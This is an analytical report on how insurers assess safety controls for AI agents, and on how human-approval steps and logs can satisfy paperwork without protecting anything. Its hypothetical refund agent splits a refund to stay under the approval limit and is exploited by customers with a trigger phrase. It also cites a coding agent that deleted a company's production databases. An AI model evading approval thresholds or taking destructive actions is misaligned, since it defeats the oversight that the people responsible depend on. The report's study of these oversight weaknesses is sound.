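# Checkbox compliance and security theater in insurance-driven AI safety controls

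## Insurance for AI agents and the controls it asks for

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, with little or no step-by-step human direction. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write code and move money, and some now buy insurance against the harm an agent may do. Insurers that sell this cover ask about controls, the safeguards meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. They may ask for human approval of risky actions, a log of what the agent does, and an attestation, which is a signed statement that a control is in place. This report covers cases where a control has the right paperwork but doesn't provide the protection.

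A hypothetical online retailer of kitchen goods uses an AI agent to read customer complaints and issue refunds. On its insurance application, the retailer states that a person approves every refund above $200, that the system logs every action the agent takes, and that the chief operating officer has signed for both. All three statements can be literally true even if nobody checks anything.

When the agent wants to refund more than $200, a support clerk gets an approval prompt and must allow or refuse the refund. On a busy day the clerk gets 300 of these prompts, nearly all harmless. The screen shows the order number and amount but not the complaint, and the clerk clicks "approve" every time. If the agent settles a $380 complaint as two refunds of $190, no prompt appears, and the statement about refunds above $200 is still true. The log goes to a storage account that nobody has opened since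 a contractor set it up, and entries expire after thirty days. The chief operating officer signed because the head of support sent a screenshot of the settings page with the approval option switched on.

Then some customers discover that a phrase about broken glass gets them a full refund without a photograph. The agent pays out $140,000 over six weeks. The retailer can produce an approval for every refund above the limit, but the log for the first twelve days has expired.

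### From application to claim

A policy goes through five steps. In the application, the retailer answers the insurer's questions, often through a broker, an intermediary who places business with insurers. In underwriting, an underwriter (the person or firm that decides whether to insure an applicant, on what terms and at what price) reads the answers and may ask for more. The underwriter then sets the premium, the price of the cover, which may be lower for an applicant with good answers. Next, the policy conditions set out which losses are covered or excluded, the most the insurer will pay, and what the retailer must keep doing, such as running the approval step. The claim comes only after a loss, when the retailer asks for payment and the insurer investigates. If the insurer finds a material misstatement in the application, it may seek rescission, the cancellation of the policy from its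 start.

Insurers ask about a control on the application, consider the answer when they underwrite and price the policy, and may make the control a condition of the policy. In the simplest version of this process, nobody outside the insured firm sees the control operate until there is a claim, by which time the control has probably failed.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, lists the tools insurers have: requiring a safety standard as a condition of cover, setting premiums that reward safer practice, auditing or directly monitoring policyholders, and refusing to pay those who broke the contract. Only audits and monitoring let an insurer check a control before a loss. Cyber insurers, who cover break-ins and data loss, long relied on annual questionnaires, but Trout reports that they now scan policyholders' systems continuously. *The Insurance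 Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is less optimistic, saying that the cyber market took about twenty years to mature and never built the means of verification that would let underwriters discipline risk as well as price it. Even continuous scanning would help little in the refund case, because it detects technical faults such as unpatched servers, not whether a clerk reads what she approves.

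Some sellers of AI insurance test a client's systems before covering them. *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (Newsmax, 2026) reports that Armilla, a specialist insurer, probes AI models for vulnerabilities and assesses whether the client's risk management follows international standards. Such a probe might well expose the broken-glass phrase, but it would reveal nothing about the clerk. The assessment also has a limit, because a risk management framework can follow a standard on paper without being applied in practice.

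Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that a policyholder's risk also shifts between the start of a policy and its renewal, as the firm changes its agents and adopts new safeguards or fails to. An honest, accurate answer in January may therefore be wrong by June.

### Four states of a control

It helps to separate four states that the single word "control" tends to blur.

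| State | The approval step | The log | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Large refunds go out with no prompt | The agent's actions leave no record | A look at the running system |
| Declared | The firm says that a person approves | The firm says that it logs everything | The application and the signature |
| Present | Prompts appear and a person answers them | Records arrive in storage | Settings, sample records, telemetry |
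| Effective | The person stops most bad refunds | Somebody spots a bad pattern in time to act | A test with a known bad refund |

Telemetry is data that a running system reports automatically about its own operation. It could confirm that the retailer's clerk answered 300 prompts on a given day, and perhaps that each answer took two seconds. Finding out whether the clerk would stop a bad refund requires sending one, usually as a planted test, which is a harmless imitation of a dangerous action.

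The other three terms describe what the firm has, but "declared" describes what it has said. A declared control may be absent, present or effective, and the signature looks the same in each case. The retailer's approval step and log are declared and present, but not effective.

Checkbox compliance means doing what someone will check for, whether or not it serves the requirement's purpose. Security theater means measures that appear to protect but have little or no effect on risk. The security technologist Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theater" in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*, mainly to describe measures that make the public feel safer. In insurance, such measures reassure the underwriter and sometimes the firm's own board.

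Checkbox compliance and security theater overlap but are not the same. Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, is the standard example of a control that spread with help from insurers. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) cites it as the precedent for AI. A firm that turns on MFA only because its insurer requires it is ticking a box, but MFA still keeps out a thief who has only a stolen password. The retailer's approval step also ticks a box, but it lets the bad refunds through.

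A false or hollow statement can also have different causes. The chief operating officer may honestly think "a person approves every refund" means that the option is switched on. The clerk has no view about the form, but she has learned from thousands of harmless prompts to answer yes. This is approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person is asked to approve many mostly harmless actions. A third cause would be deceit, if the officer knew that the support team had switched the prompts off in March and signed anyway. An underwriter cannot tell these causes apart from the form, and they need different remedies. A more exact question would help an officer who misunderstood. It would do little for the clerk, who needs fewer and more informative prompts, and it would not stop an officer who is willing to lie.

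### The market in late 2026

Most insurance against harm by AI agents comes from policies that never mention AI. A cyber, professional liability or general liability policy may pay for a loss that an agent causes, which insurers call silent coverage. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was silent as of March 2026. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, gives the same share for insured AI risk in general and credits it to Aon, a large insurance broker. Three of Trout's co-authors work at Aon, so both figures may come from the same estimate. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells dedicated AI coverage and would gain if silent coverage ended.

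If the estimate is even roughly right, insurers have probably never asked about the approval step for most of the agent risk they cover, which is a more basic problem than checkbox compliance. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting firms at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, says underwriters currently collect little data on how policyholders use AI and often cannot tell whether a policyholder uses it at all.

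Insurers have begun to exclude AI from these older policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for much of the US industry, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, it removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed across 49 states by mid-2026, but calls the rollout so far limited. An insurer that files an exclusion may never use it. The office's parent company, Verisk, is considering a further exclusion for agents, Hindustan Times reports, and the broker Marsh has told insurers that it will advise clients to buy coverage elsewhere if their insurer imposes such clauses.

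The retailer's loss is purely financial, so it would look first to its cyber policy, but that may not cover the loss either. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes how a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a company, in nine seconds in April 2026, with no attacker involved. Cyber policies tend to be written for intrusions, and may not cover damage by an agent that acts with valid credentials. Some cyber insurers now add explicit AI cover, often with a much lower limit. A $5 million program might pay at most $500,000 on an AI claim.

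The market for dedicated AI policies is new and small. The reinsurer Munich Re covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times. AIUC launched publicly in 2025 with a plan to sell liability cover together with a standard named AIUC-1 and independent audits that try to make agents fail, Fortune (2025) reported. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to underwriters, says most companies have not bought an AI-specific policy.

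The product closest to the refund case is a policy that Cowbell, a US insurer, has announced for small and medium-sized businesses that use agents. Its underwriting includes AI-specific factors for observability, autonomy and governance. Cover becomes available on January 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, and can extend to misdirected transactions. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) lists events that trigger cover, including when an agent exceeds its authorized scope, acts without required approval, produces inaccurate outputs or fails to operate within established controls.

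The retailer would have difficulty claiming under the clause on approval, because a clerk had clicked to approve every refund above $200. It would have to argue instead that the agent's outputs were inaccurate or that the agent had acted outside its controls, and the outcome would depend on the full policy wording. An approval step in which clerks click without checking could therefore weaken the firm's protection against bad refunds and also complicate its claim for them.

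### What underwriters believe and what businesses report

Trout and colleagues compare two 2025 surveys that together suggest underwriters may be overconfident. In one, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's who responded rated their policyholders' handling of AI risk as adequate. In the other, only about a fifth of businesses said they had a mature model for governing AI agents.

The first figure comes from the Lloyd's Market Association, which collected 144 responses in mid-2025, 94% of them from underwriters. In 45% of responses, policyholders' existing procedures were rated adequate to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in most cases, in 37% adequate to prevent a severe loss, and in 18% inadequate. "Nearly half" therefore understates confidence in the procedures, since four in five responses were some version of "adequate". The second figure comes from Deloitte's *State of AI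 in the Enterprise* (2026), which surveyed 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries and found that 21% reported a mature governance model for agents.

The difference between 21 and 45 does not measure misplaced trust, because the surveys asked different people different questions. The Lloyd's respondents considered all kinds of AI, including self-driving cars, and judged the firms they insure, while Deloitte's respondents judged their own firms, and only on agents. "Mature" is also a higher standard than "adequate", and some businesses without a mature model may have few agents to govern. Trout and colleagues add that underwriters may have turned away the worst applicants, though they doubt that this explains the whole gap.

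One scenario in the Lloyd's survey concerned AI that gives a client wrong professional advice. A third of respondents did not know whether policyholders test their AI adequately, yet 89% judged the existing risk management adequate. So at least a fifth of respondents, and possibly as many as a third, judged the risk management adequate without knowing whether the testing was. There were at most nineteen respondents, and the association says it gathered opinions, not risk management data. Still, the result is what one would expect from underwriters who know about controls mainly from what policyholders declare.

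### Why the question needs several kinds of evidence

No single source traces a control from the signed insurance application to the moment it stops an agent's action. Application forms and standards show what an insurer accepts as a declaration. Experiments can measure a reviewer's catch rate, the share of dangerous actions the reviewer stops, although people may pay more attention in a study than they do at work. Claims statistics can show whether firms that declare a control suffer fewer losses, but those firms tend to differ from others in other ways too. Court cases and incident reports describe ineffective controls in detail, but they come from firms where something went wrong, so they can't show how common the problem is. Trials of auditing methods can show whether an outsider would have noticed an ineffective control. Incentive theory helps explain whether the insurer has any reason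 to check.

Direct evidence on insured AI agents is thin under each of these headings, and the Lloyd's Market Association notes a lack of claims data even for AI in general. Much of what follows comes from cyber insurance and applies to agents only by analogy. The analogy is weakest for human approval, because multi-factor authentication requires the same proof all day, while a person approving an agent's actions may become less attentive as the day goes on.

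## Why an insurer might pay for documents: the incentive argument

A firm that wants insurance for its AI agent can spend money on documenting a control or on making it work. An underwriter can inspect the documents from a desk. But if the control is a clerk who must read each complaint before approving a refund, somebody has to watch her to find out whether she does. Economists have studied this problem mostly in the workplace, where some tasks are easy to measure and others are not.

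### Paying for the task that shows

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. A model in which the worker has only one task cannot represent this concern. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes moving from narrow models of performance pay to models in which employees have several tasks.

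The 1991 model has a buyer and a worker. (Economists call them the principal and the agent, but this agent is a person or a firm, not an AI agent.) The worker divides effort between t₁, which the buyer can measure, and t₂, which the buyer cannot. The buyer sees x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error with variance σ², and pays αx + β, a fixed wage β plus α for each measured unit. The worker chooses the efforts that leave the most pay after subtracting C(t₁, t₂), the personal cost of the work. The rate that is best for the two of them together is then

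α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the buyer of a little more effort on each task, and r is the worker's aversion to risk. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it. C₁₂, the important term, measures how doing more of one task changes how hard it is to do more of the other. When C₁₂ is positive, the tasks draw on the same hours, and the buyer should pay less for the measured one, however accurate the measurement. When it is negative, doing one task makes the other easier, and the buyer should pay more for the measured one.

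Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a case in which the best bonus is zero. A homeowner hires a contractor whose work is worthless without some care that nobody can measure, and who will take some care without a bonus. Any bonus for finishing on time would draw all the contractor's effort to speed, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price. Commercial construction contracts often do reward timely completion, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to the commercial buyer's ability to specify and monitor quality.

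In the insurance case, the insurer is the buyer, the applicant is the worker, and α is the premium credit, a discount for documenting a control. Whether the credit crowds out real protection depends on C₁₂, which could have either sign. A firm has to keep a log before anyone can read it, so a reward for keeping logs may help. But a head of support who spends two days collecting screenshots for the insurer has two fewer days to sit with the clerks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a buyer often does better by giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A firm that divided the work this way would protect its reviewers' time but not their budget.

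The model was not built for insurers. Insurance differs from employment in an important way because an insurer eventually observes an outcome through the claims it receives. For rare losses, though, a year without claims is weak evidence that a firm's controls work, since a firm whose clerk approves everything may go several years before anyone exploits this.

### When a firm pays for real review

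The figures in this example are invented. The online retailer can document its approval step for $10,000 a year, which pays for a written procedure, screenshots and a signature. Real review costs $90,000 more, for extra staff and a screen that shows the complaint. The insurer takes $30,000 off the premium of any client that documents the step.

Let S be the average yearly loss that real review would save the retailer itself, q the chance in a given year that the insurer checks, and F the penalty if it finds that nobody is reviewing. The retailer has three options worth considering:

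- It claims no control and gets no credit, for a net gain of 0.
- It produces the documents only, for a net gain of $20,000 − qF.
- It produces the documents and pays for real review, for a net gain of S − $70,000.

Real review is better for the retailer than documents alone when S + qF is more than $90,000. The credit doesn't affect this comparison because the retailer collects it either way. For real review to also be better than claiming nothing, S must be more than $70,000.

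Now suppose real review would prevent $200,000 of losses in an average year. If the policy pays 60% of such losses, the retailer bears the rest, so S is $80,000. S falls to $40,000 if the policy pays 80% and rises to $100,000 if it pays half.

| What review saves the retailer (S) | No checks | A 10% chance of a check, with a $300,000 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | Documents only | No claim to have the control |
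| $80,000 | Documents only | Documents and real review |
| $100,000 | Documents and real review | Documents and real review |

Checks produce real review only in the middle row. The firm in the bottom row would review anyway, and the firm in the top row gives up the credit when it faces a possible check. Giving up the credit is honest, but it leaves the refunds unprotected.

A bigger credit can encourage a firm to produce documents without doing real review. If the insurer raises the credit to $70,000 without checking more often, the firm in the top row gains $30,000 from documents alone but only $10,000 from real review, so it signs a statement it would otherwise have declined to sign. Making the control a condition of cover has the same effect if the firm values the cover enough, because refusing to sign would leave it uninsured. More pressure to declare a control leads to more real controls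 only if the risk of being caught also rises.

The example also involves moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because somebody else will pay. Without insurance, the retailer would bear the whole $200,000 and would spend $90,000 to avoid it. The policy created the need for checks by reducing this incentive.

In cyber insurance, most security controls cost far more than they save in premiums, according to Woods and Moore's *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, which draws on interviews with nine underwriters in the Lloyd's market and several earlier studies. One underwriter said "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs", and an earlier analysis of filings with US regulators found that 45% of the pricing formulas left out information security altogether. Woods and Moore compare discounts for controls that a firm already has to student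 discounts at cinemas, which don't encourage people to go to university.

### When an insurer pays for a check

Under the same invented policy, the insurer pays 60% of the losses, so real review would save it $120,000 a year per client. Suppose 30% of the clients that document the approval step have nobody really reviewing anything, and a proper check, in which someone watches the clerk at work, costs $20,000. Suppose also that half of the clients caught this way fix the problem and the other half lose the credit. On average, the insurer then avoids $18,000 in claims and takes back $4,500 in credits for each client it checks, which leaves it $2,500 ahead after paying for the check.

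A rival now offers the same cover to clients that submit only a form. If one client in ten leaves to avoid the check, and each client is worth $40,000 a year to the insurer, checking costs another $4,000 per client. Checking now leaves the insurer $1,500 per client worse off, so it has a reason to accept the form.

Cyber insurers face this kind of pressure. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report that many kept using questionnaires instead of more accurate methods to avoid upsetting clients. Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and clients to press for light assessments of AI as well. Woods and Moore describe brokers who steered applicants toward the insurers with the least demanding procedures. For larger clients, underwriters often replaced the form with a meeting or phone call in which some questions went unanswered. Brokers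 earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain more from negotiating broad cover with few duties than a lower price with more duties.

An insurer's checks also benefit its competitors. If a check leads the retailer to start real review and the retailer continues it for a second year, the insurer avoids another $120,000 of claims on average without paying for a new check, but only if the retailer stays with that insurer. A rival that spent nothing on the check can win the now safer retailer with a lower premium and benefit from the reduced claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) takes this point from the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, and notes, citing a study of Swiss housing insurance, that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

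Insurers could avoid undercutting one another by agreeing on a minimum check, as the payment card companies did when they jointly wrote a security standard for merchants. Woods and Moore think insurers who did the same would probably violate competition law. Trout is more hopeful about the United States, where the McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law, but not from its ban on boycotts.

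Random checks seem cheaper, but before a loss an insurer probably has no penalty large enough to make them work. In the middle row of the table, a one-in-ten chance of a check, which would cost the insurer only $2,000 per client, was enough because the penalty was $300,000. An insurer has no power to fine anybody. It can withdraw a $30,000 credit or refuse to renew, after which the client goes to the rival. For a firm of this size, only an unpaid claim is likely to cost as much as $300,000, and a claim arises only after a loss.

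### Disputing the claim instead

An insurer that skips the check can still investigate when a large claim arrives and, if the application was false, refuse to pay or seek to rescind the policy. Suppose a client with no real review has a 2% chance each year of a $1 million claim, disputing the claim costs the insurer $150,000, and the insurer wins 40% of disputes. For each such client, disputes cost the insurer an average of $3,000 a year and save it $8,000. Waiting is cheaper than the $20,000 check because the insurer spends money only on clients that make a claim.

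The same possibility adds $8,000 to the retailer's expected cost of relying on documents alone. In the middle row of the table, $80,000 plus $8,000 is still less than $90,000, so the retailer doesn't pay for review. The right to dispute claims therefore saves the insurer money without preventing any bad refunds. In practice, the threat of a dispute may be even weaker, because the person who signs the form in January probably isn't thinking about a lawsuit three years later.

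Payment cards are a real example of rules enforced after the fact. Woods and Moore report that in nearly all high-profile thefts of card data, investigators decided afterward that the merchant had broken the card industry's rules. They argue that this weakened the incentive to comply, because a merchant that spends heavily on compliance can still expect investigators to find a fault after a theft.

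Disputing claims has drawbacks for an insurer, because its product is a promise to pay. Woods and Moore recall that the underwriter Cuthbert Heath became famous for offering to pay every claim from the 1906 San Francisco earthquake in full. They describe Columbia Casualty's case against Cottage Health System as the first in which a cyber insurer denied cover because a client's security was weaker than the client had stated in its application. A later case, Travelers v. International Control Services, concerned a signed statement about multi-factor authentication.

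The retailer's statement about approvals on the form was literally true, so an insurer would struggle to prove it false. An insurer that had watched the clerk at work before issuing the policy would also struggle to argue that the statement was misleading to it. An insurer that expects to rely on disputes therefore has some reason not to look too closely beforehand.

### When nobody is cheating

In this calculation, the retailer knows its approval step doesn't work. Sociologists have described how firms can reach the same result while everyone involved believes the control works.

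From the 1980s, auditing methods developed for company accounts spread to hospitals, universities and environmental management in Britain. The accounting scholar Michael Power studied this change in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) and argued that auditors often examine an organization's system of control instead of the work itself. Organizations respond by building systems that are easy to audit, and the audit reassures people whether or not the work has improved. Woods and Moore draw on Power's later book about the rise of risk management. In discussing reputation risk, it describes how organizations rated by outside agencies gradually adopted the raters' criteria in place of values suited to their own circumstances. Woods and Moore fear that cyber policyholders will likewise improve their security scores without improving their security. This is an instance of Goodhart's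 law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination but said little about what an employer had to do. She surveyed organizations about when they had created antidiscrimination policies, special offices and grievance procedures, and later analyzed federal court opinions. Employers built visible structures that signaled attention to the law, sometimes with little change in how they hired or promoted people. Judges increasingly accepted these structures as evidence of compliance, a pattern she called symbolic compliance. Rules about AI oversight are similarly vague. If "human approval" has no agreed meaning, firms will help define it by what they install, and underwriters may come to accept a version because it is common.

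Shauhin Talesh applied Edelman's approach to insurance. According to Trout, Talesh's 2015 study of employment practices insurance, which covers employers against discrimination claims, found that insurers mostly coached employers to avoid being sued and did less to promote a healthy workplace. Talesh's 2018 study of cyber insurance drew on industry conferences, webinars and marketing documents, and described insurers as "compliance managers" for their clients. Woods and Moore point out that this evidence comes from insurers' accounts of themselves, and that Talesh left open how much insurers' services are worth. A 2021 study by Talesh and Bryan Cunningham found that new data tools had changed how insurers advertise, underwrite and price, but that their effect on insurers' behavior seemed minimal and "largely symbolic".

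None of these studies concerned AI agents or measured whether symbolic controls led to more losses. They do show that the arithmetic leaves out honest mistakes. A penalty deters only people who think they might deserve it, so an officer who has honestly misread the form has no reason to fear a check, however large F is.

### The argument over AI

Legal scholars disagree about whether insurers make their clients safer. In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that private insurers are in some areas better than government at collecting the information needed to set safety standards, and could create better incentives. Abraham and Schwarcz named this view the "regulation thesis" and disputed it in 2022. In Trout's account, sceptics can point to insurers that failed to limit moral hazard, underpriced risk to win customers, and even encouraged box-checking.

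Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, apply the sceptical view to AI, using cyber insurance as evidence. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to help the cyber insurance market grow, believing that insurers would identify the best security practices and reward them with lower premiums. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers never managed to do so. Past losses were a poor guide because incidents went unreported and attackers changed their methods, and insurers' questionnaires missed details such as old accounts on which a firm had forgotten to enable MFA. Most insurers therefore set prices by revenue and industry, so clients learn that better security will not lower their premiums. Insurers also often cannot learn from their own claims which safeguards work, the paper argues, because the lawyers who oversee investigations may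 not want the missing safeguards written down. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to require some "symbolic safeguards" that reduce the risk of a lawsuit without making the system safer.

Trout accepts much of this history but rejects the general conclusion. His test is whether an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that the insurance creates. An insurer can pass this test when its clients would take too little care even without insurance, because of competition, overconfidence or a lack of money to pay for the harm they might cause. In the worked example, an uninsured retailer would pay for review if its managers knew that review saves $200,000 a year. If they wrongly believed that it saves $50,000, they would not pay for it, and an insurer with better information could make the firm safer than it would be without insurance.

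In Trout's account, whether insurers make the effort depends on several conditions. They try harder with large commercial clients than with consumers and small businesses, and when a single loss could be catastrophic. They do better when they specialize in one industry, and better still when the policyholders own the insurer (a mutual). Clear and strict legal liability helps because it leaves less to gain from legal maneuvering. Insurers may make less effort in a "soft" market, where they compete hard for customers, and have more leverage to ask for more in a "hard" market, where cover is scarce. His best example is nuclear power, where a specialist insurer employs engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums to what it finds.

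An insurer can predict costs for a whole group without knowing which clients are careful. This weakens a common reply to the sceptics, that insurers have every reason to check because they pay the claims. A 2002 Cato Institute article argues that competition rewards insurers that predict costs better than their rivals, while slow ones lose money and either correct themselves or disappear. In the worked example, 70% of the firms that document the approval step really do review refunds, so a firm with documents costs the insurer an average of $84,000 a year less than a firm with no review. The insurer can give every documented firm a $30,000 credit and still save an average of $54,000 per firm, without learning which 30% do not review refunds.

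Both sides of the AI debate describe something like this in the cyber market. Schwarcz and Wolff say that crude measures such as size and sector may be enough to keep insurers solvent, and Trout says cyber insurers have kept claims well under control relative to premiums. He thinks even crude prices do some good, because a premium that rises with the scale of deployment discourages a firm from deploying too much. Such a premium would give the retailer a reason to let its agent handle fewer refunds, but it wouldn't reward the retailer for having the clerk read them.

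Trout also replies that insurers can refuse cover as well as set prices, as cyber insurers now do with firms that lack MFA, and that testing a live AI system costs far less than testing a nuclear plant. If the check in the example cost $5,000 instead of $20,000, the insurer would gain from it even after losing one client in ten, but these tests examine only the agent and leave the clerk untested.

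Both sides write mainly about companies that develop AI, so their arguments apply only by analogy to a retailer that uses an AI agent for refunds. Trout's own conditions give little reason for optimism about such a retailer. People in the industry told him that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention, whereas Cowbell's product is for small and medium-sized businesses and some cyber insurers cap AI claims at $500,000. For policies of that size, Schwarcz and Wolff's prediction seems more likely to hold. Specialist insurers are the most likely exception, since Trout notes that even the sceptics think niche insurers can reduce losses.

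### What documents are good for

An insurer might favor controls that a firm can document because inspecting firms is expensive. An underwriter with 200 applications from small businesses cannot visit them all, and at $20,000 each the checks would cost $4 million. Forms also make applicants comparable. One of Woods and Moore's interviewees thought standard forms could produce a database for analysis, but saw large clients moving toward meetings and calls instead. If lawyers keep any mention of missing safeguards out of the records made after an incident, the application may be the only written record of what the firm had.

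Requiring documents can also set a minimum standard. A firm that has to produce a screenshot of the approval setting must at least have the setting, and some firms will discover while filling in the form that they don't. Trout recommends that insurers of AI require a robust safety standard before they issue any policy. Where liability depends only on whether a firm met the usual practice of its industry, insurers have good reason to bring every client up to that practice. But Trout warns that a dominant insurer has much less reason to raise it, because a higher standard would expose all its clients to more liability.

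A document is stronger evidence of a control the more it would cost to produce without that control. In the worked example, the paperwork costs $10,000 whether or not anyone reviews refunds, so a $30,000 credit attracts careful and careless firms alike. If faking the evidence cost more than $30,000, careless firms would stop asking for the credit, and only firms that had earned it would get it. A list of refunds that the clerk refused last month, with her reasons, is harder to fake than a screenshot. A firm that reviews refunds can produce the list at almost no extra cost, while a firm that doesn't would have to invent it. However, a language model can now invent plausible reasons very cheaply, so the underwriter would also need some way to match the list to refunds that the agent really requested.

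## What application forms and certification standards accept as proof

An underwriter usually learns about a control from an applicant's answer to a question, and the wording of the question limits what the answer can prove. The retailer can truthfully answer yes to "Do you log everything the agent does?" even though it has no good answer to "Who read the log last month, and what did they find?" Several researchers have collected cyber insurers' application forms and sorted the questions in them. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents from the insurance startup AIUC, comes with guidance on the evidence an auditor should see.

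### What cyber insurers ask

For *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, Adriko and Nurse (2024) searched the web for application forms and found 68 from 2016 to 2023, with 29 from the UK, 26 from the United States and 13 from Australia. They matched the questions to three security standards. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is a US guide that divides security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme with five basic technical controls.

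For ISO 27001 and the NIST framework, a form covered a section fully if it had a question on every topic in it, and partly if it had a question on at least one. ISO 27001's section on staff, for example, has three topics (before, during and after employment), so a form with a question only about staff training covered it partly. Cyber Essentials is simpler, and a single question was enough to cover a control fully.

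The average form had 26 questions about security, though a few had fewer than five and one had 168. Nearly all (97%) had at least one question on the "protect" function, such as whether the firm makes daily backups, and 90% had at least one on "detect". Fewer than one in five asked how the firm would respond to an attack, and 4% asked how it would recover. Firewalls, one of the five Cyber Essentials controls, came up in 84% of forms. User access control, the closest of the five to limiting what an AI agent may do, came up in 60%.

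These percentages count topics, so they are a poor measure of how thorough the questions were. One question about antivirus software earns full marks for malware protection under Cyber Essentials, so a form could score 100% with five yes-or-no questions. Adriko and Nurse report that many questions concerned only whether a control existed or how the firm had designed it, but they don't count them. Their clearest example is detection. Under the NIST framework, firms should test and improve their detection processes, yet no form covered how the applicant had set up detection or whether it worked.

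Romanosky and colleagues (2019), whose study Adriko and Nurse summarize, read 34 security questionnaires from US states, dated 2007 to 2017. They drew their categories from the questions themselves rather than from a standard, and ended up with data handling, technology, policies and procedures, and legal compliance. Policies and procedures were the most prominent, while few questions concerned hiring or access control. In the newer forms that Adriko and Nurse studied, technical controls outweighed governance, and half the forms had no question about security policies. The studies sorted questions differently and covered different countries, so the contrast may not reflect a change by insurers. If it does, the change is probably for the better, because a firewall, like MFA, gives some protection even to a firm that is only ticking a box.

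An earlier study by Woods and colleagues covered 24 US and UK application forms from 2008 to 2016 and found that insurers concentrated on controls against losses they would have to pay for, such as backups and malware defense. For his Oxford thesis, *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer*, Woods (2019) surveyed underwriters at nine UK insurance firms about how important they considered different areas of security, then compared their answers with the number of questions on each area in the forms. The two did not always match. The sample is small, but the mismatch suggests that applicants may misjudge an insurer's priorities if they infer them from the form.

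Woods also collected 26 filings in which US insurers describe to regulators how they price cyber cover, and extracted 6,218 prices from them. The insurers adjust a premium by factors for the policyholder's revenue, the policy limit and the deductible (the part of a loss the policyholder pays), and at least one adjusts it for security controls. In an invented example, if the retailer's premium is $50,000 before adjustment and a declared approval step has a factor of 0.9, answering "yes" lowers the premium by $5,000. The formula would need a second factor for whether the clerk reads anything, and many insurers' formulas have neither factor.

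### Existence, coverage and performance

A question about a control can concern its existence, its coverage (how much of the firm's activity it applies to) or its performance. Most of the forms in Adriko and Nurse's sample included an existence question about intrusion detection systems, which look for signs of an attack. A question from the Australian insurer Emergence, "Do you protect all PII and other sensitive data through Encryption?", is about coverage, because a firm that encrypts only its laptops should answer no. (PII is personally identifiable information.)

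MFL, a UK broker, came closest to asking about performance. Its form asks whether specialists test the applicant's network at least once a year by trying to break in. A "yes" establishes that a test took place but not its result. Applicants who answer "no" are offered a remote audit by a specialist. This helps honest firms, but it also means that the firms most likely to get a closer look are those that admit a weakness.

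Vague or rigid wording creates further problems. Adriko and Nurse point to a question that asks whether a firm "regularly" installs updates but doesn't define "regularly". Another of their examples asks whether a firm uses antivirus software and updates it monthly, and a firm that updates every two weeks might answer no. A question about whether a person approves all "high-risk" actions by an AI agent would be similarly vague, because each applicant would decide what counts as high-risk. Some insurers define security terms on the form, which could help an officer who would otherwise misread the question.

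More detailed questions take longer to answer and also create a security risk. Adriko and Nurse warn that attackers who break into an insurer could use its forms to learn how clients' systems are set up, since some forms ask for the make and model of the firewall. The same concern applies to AI agents. If a leaked form gave the retailer's $200 approval limit, a fraudster could stay under it by requesting two refunds of $190.

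Insurers may also not know which answers predict losses. Woods calculates that an experiment would need more than 8,600 organizations to detect any effect from a security product that halved the number of attacks, because fewer than 0.3% of firms in most industries have a recorded incident each year. An insurer that can't tell which controls work has little basis for choosing detailed questions about them.

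This evidence all comes from cyber insurance, and none of the studies reports questions about AI agents. If insurers wrote AI forms the same way, they would ask whether a person approves risky actions and whether the firm keeps logs, and the retailer would pass. Newer AI forms may be better. Cowbell, whose 2023 cyber form is in Adriko and Nurse's sample, has announced underwriting factors for observability and autonomy. But an insurer could assess observability with one yes-or-no question or with a request for the results of the last log review.

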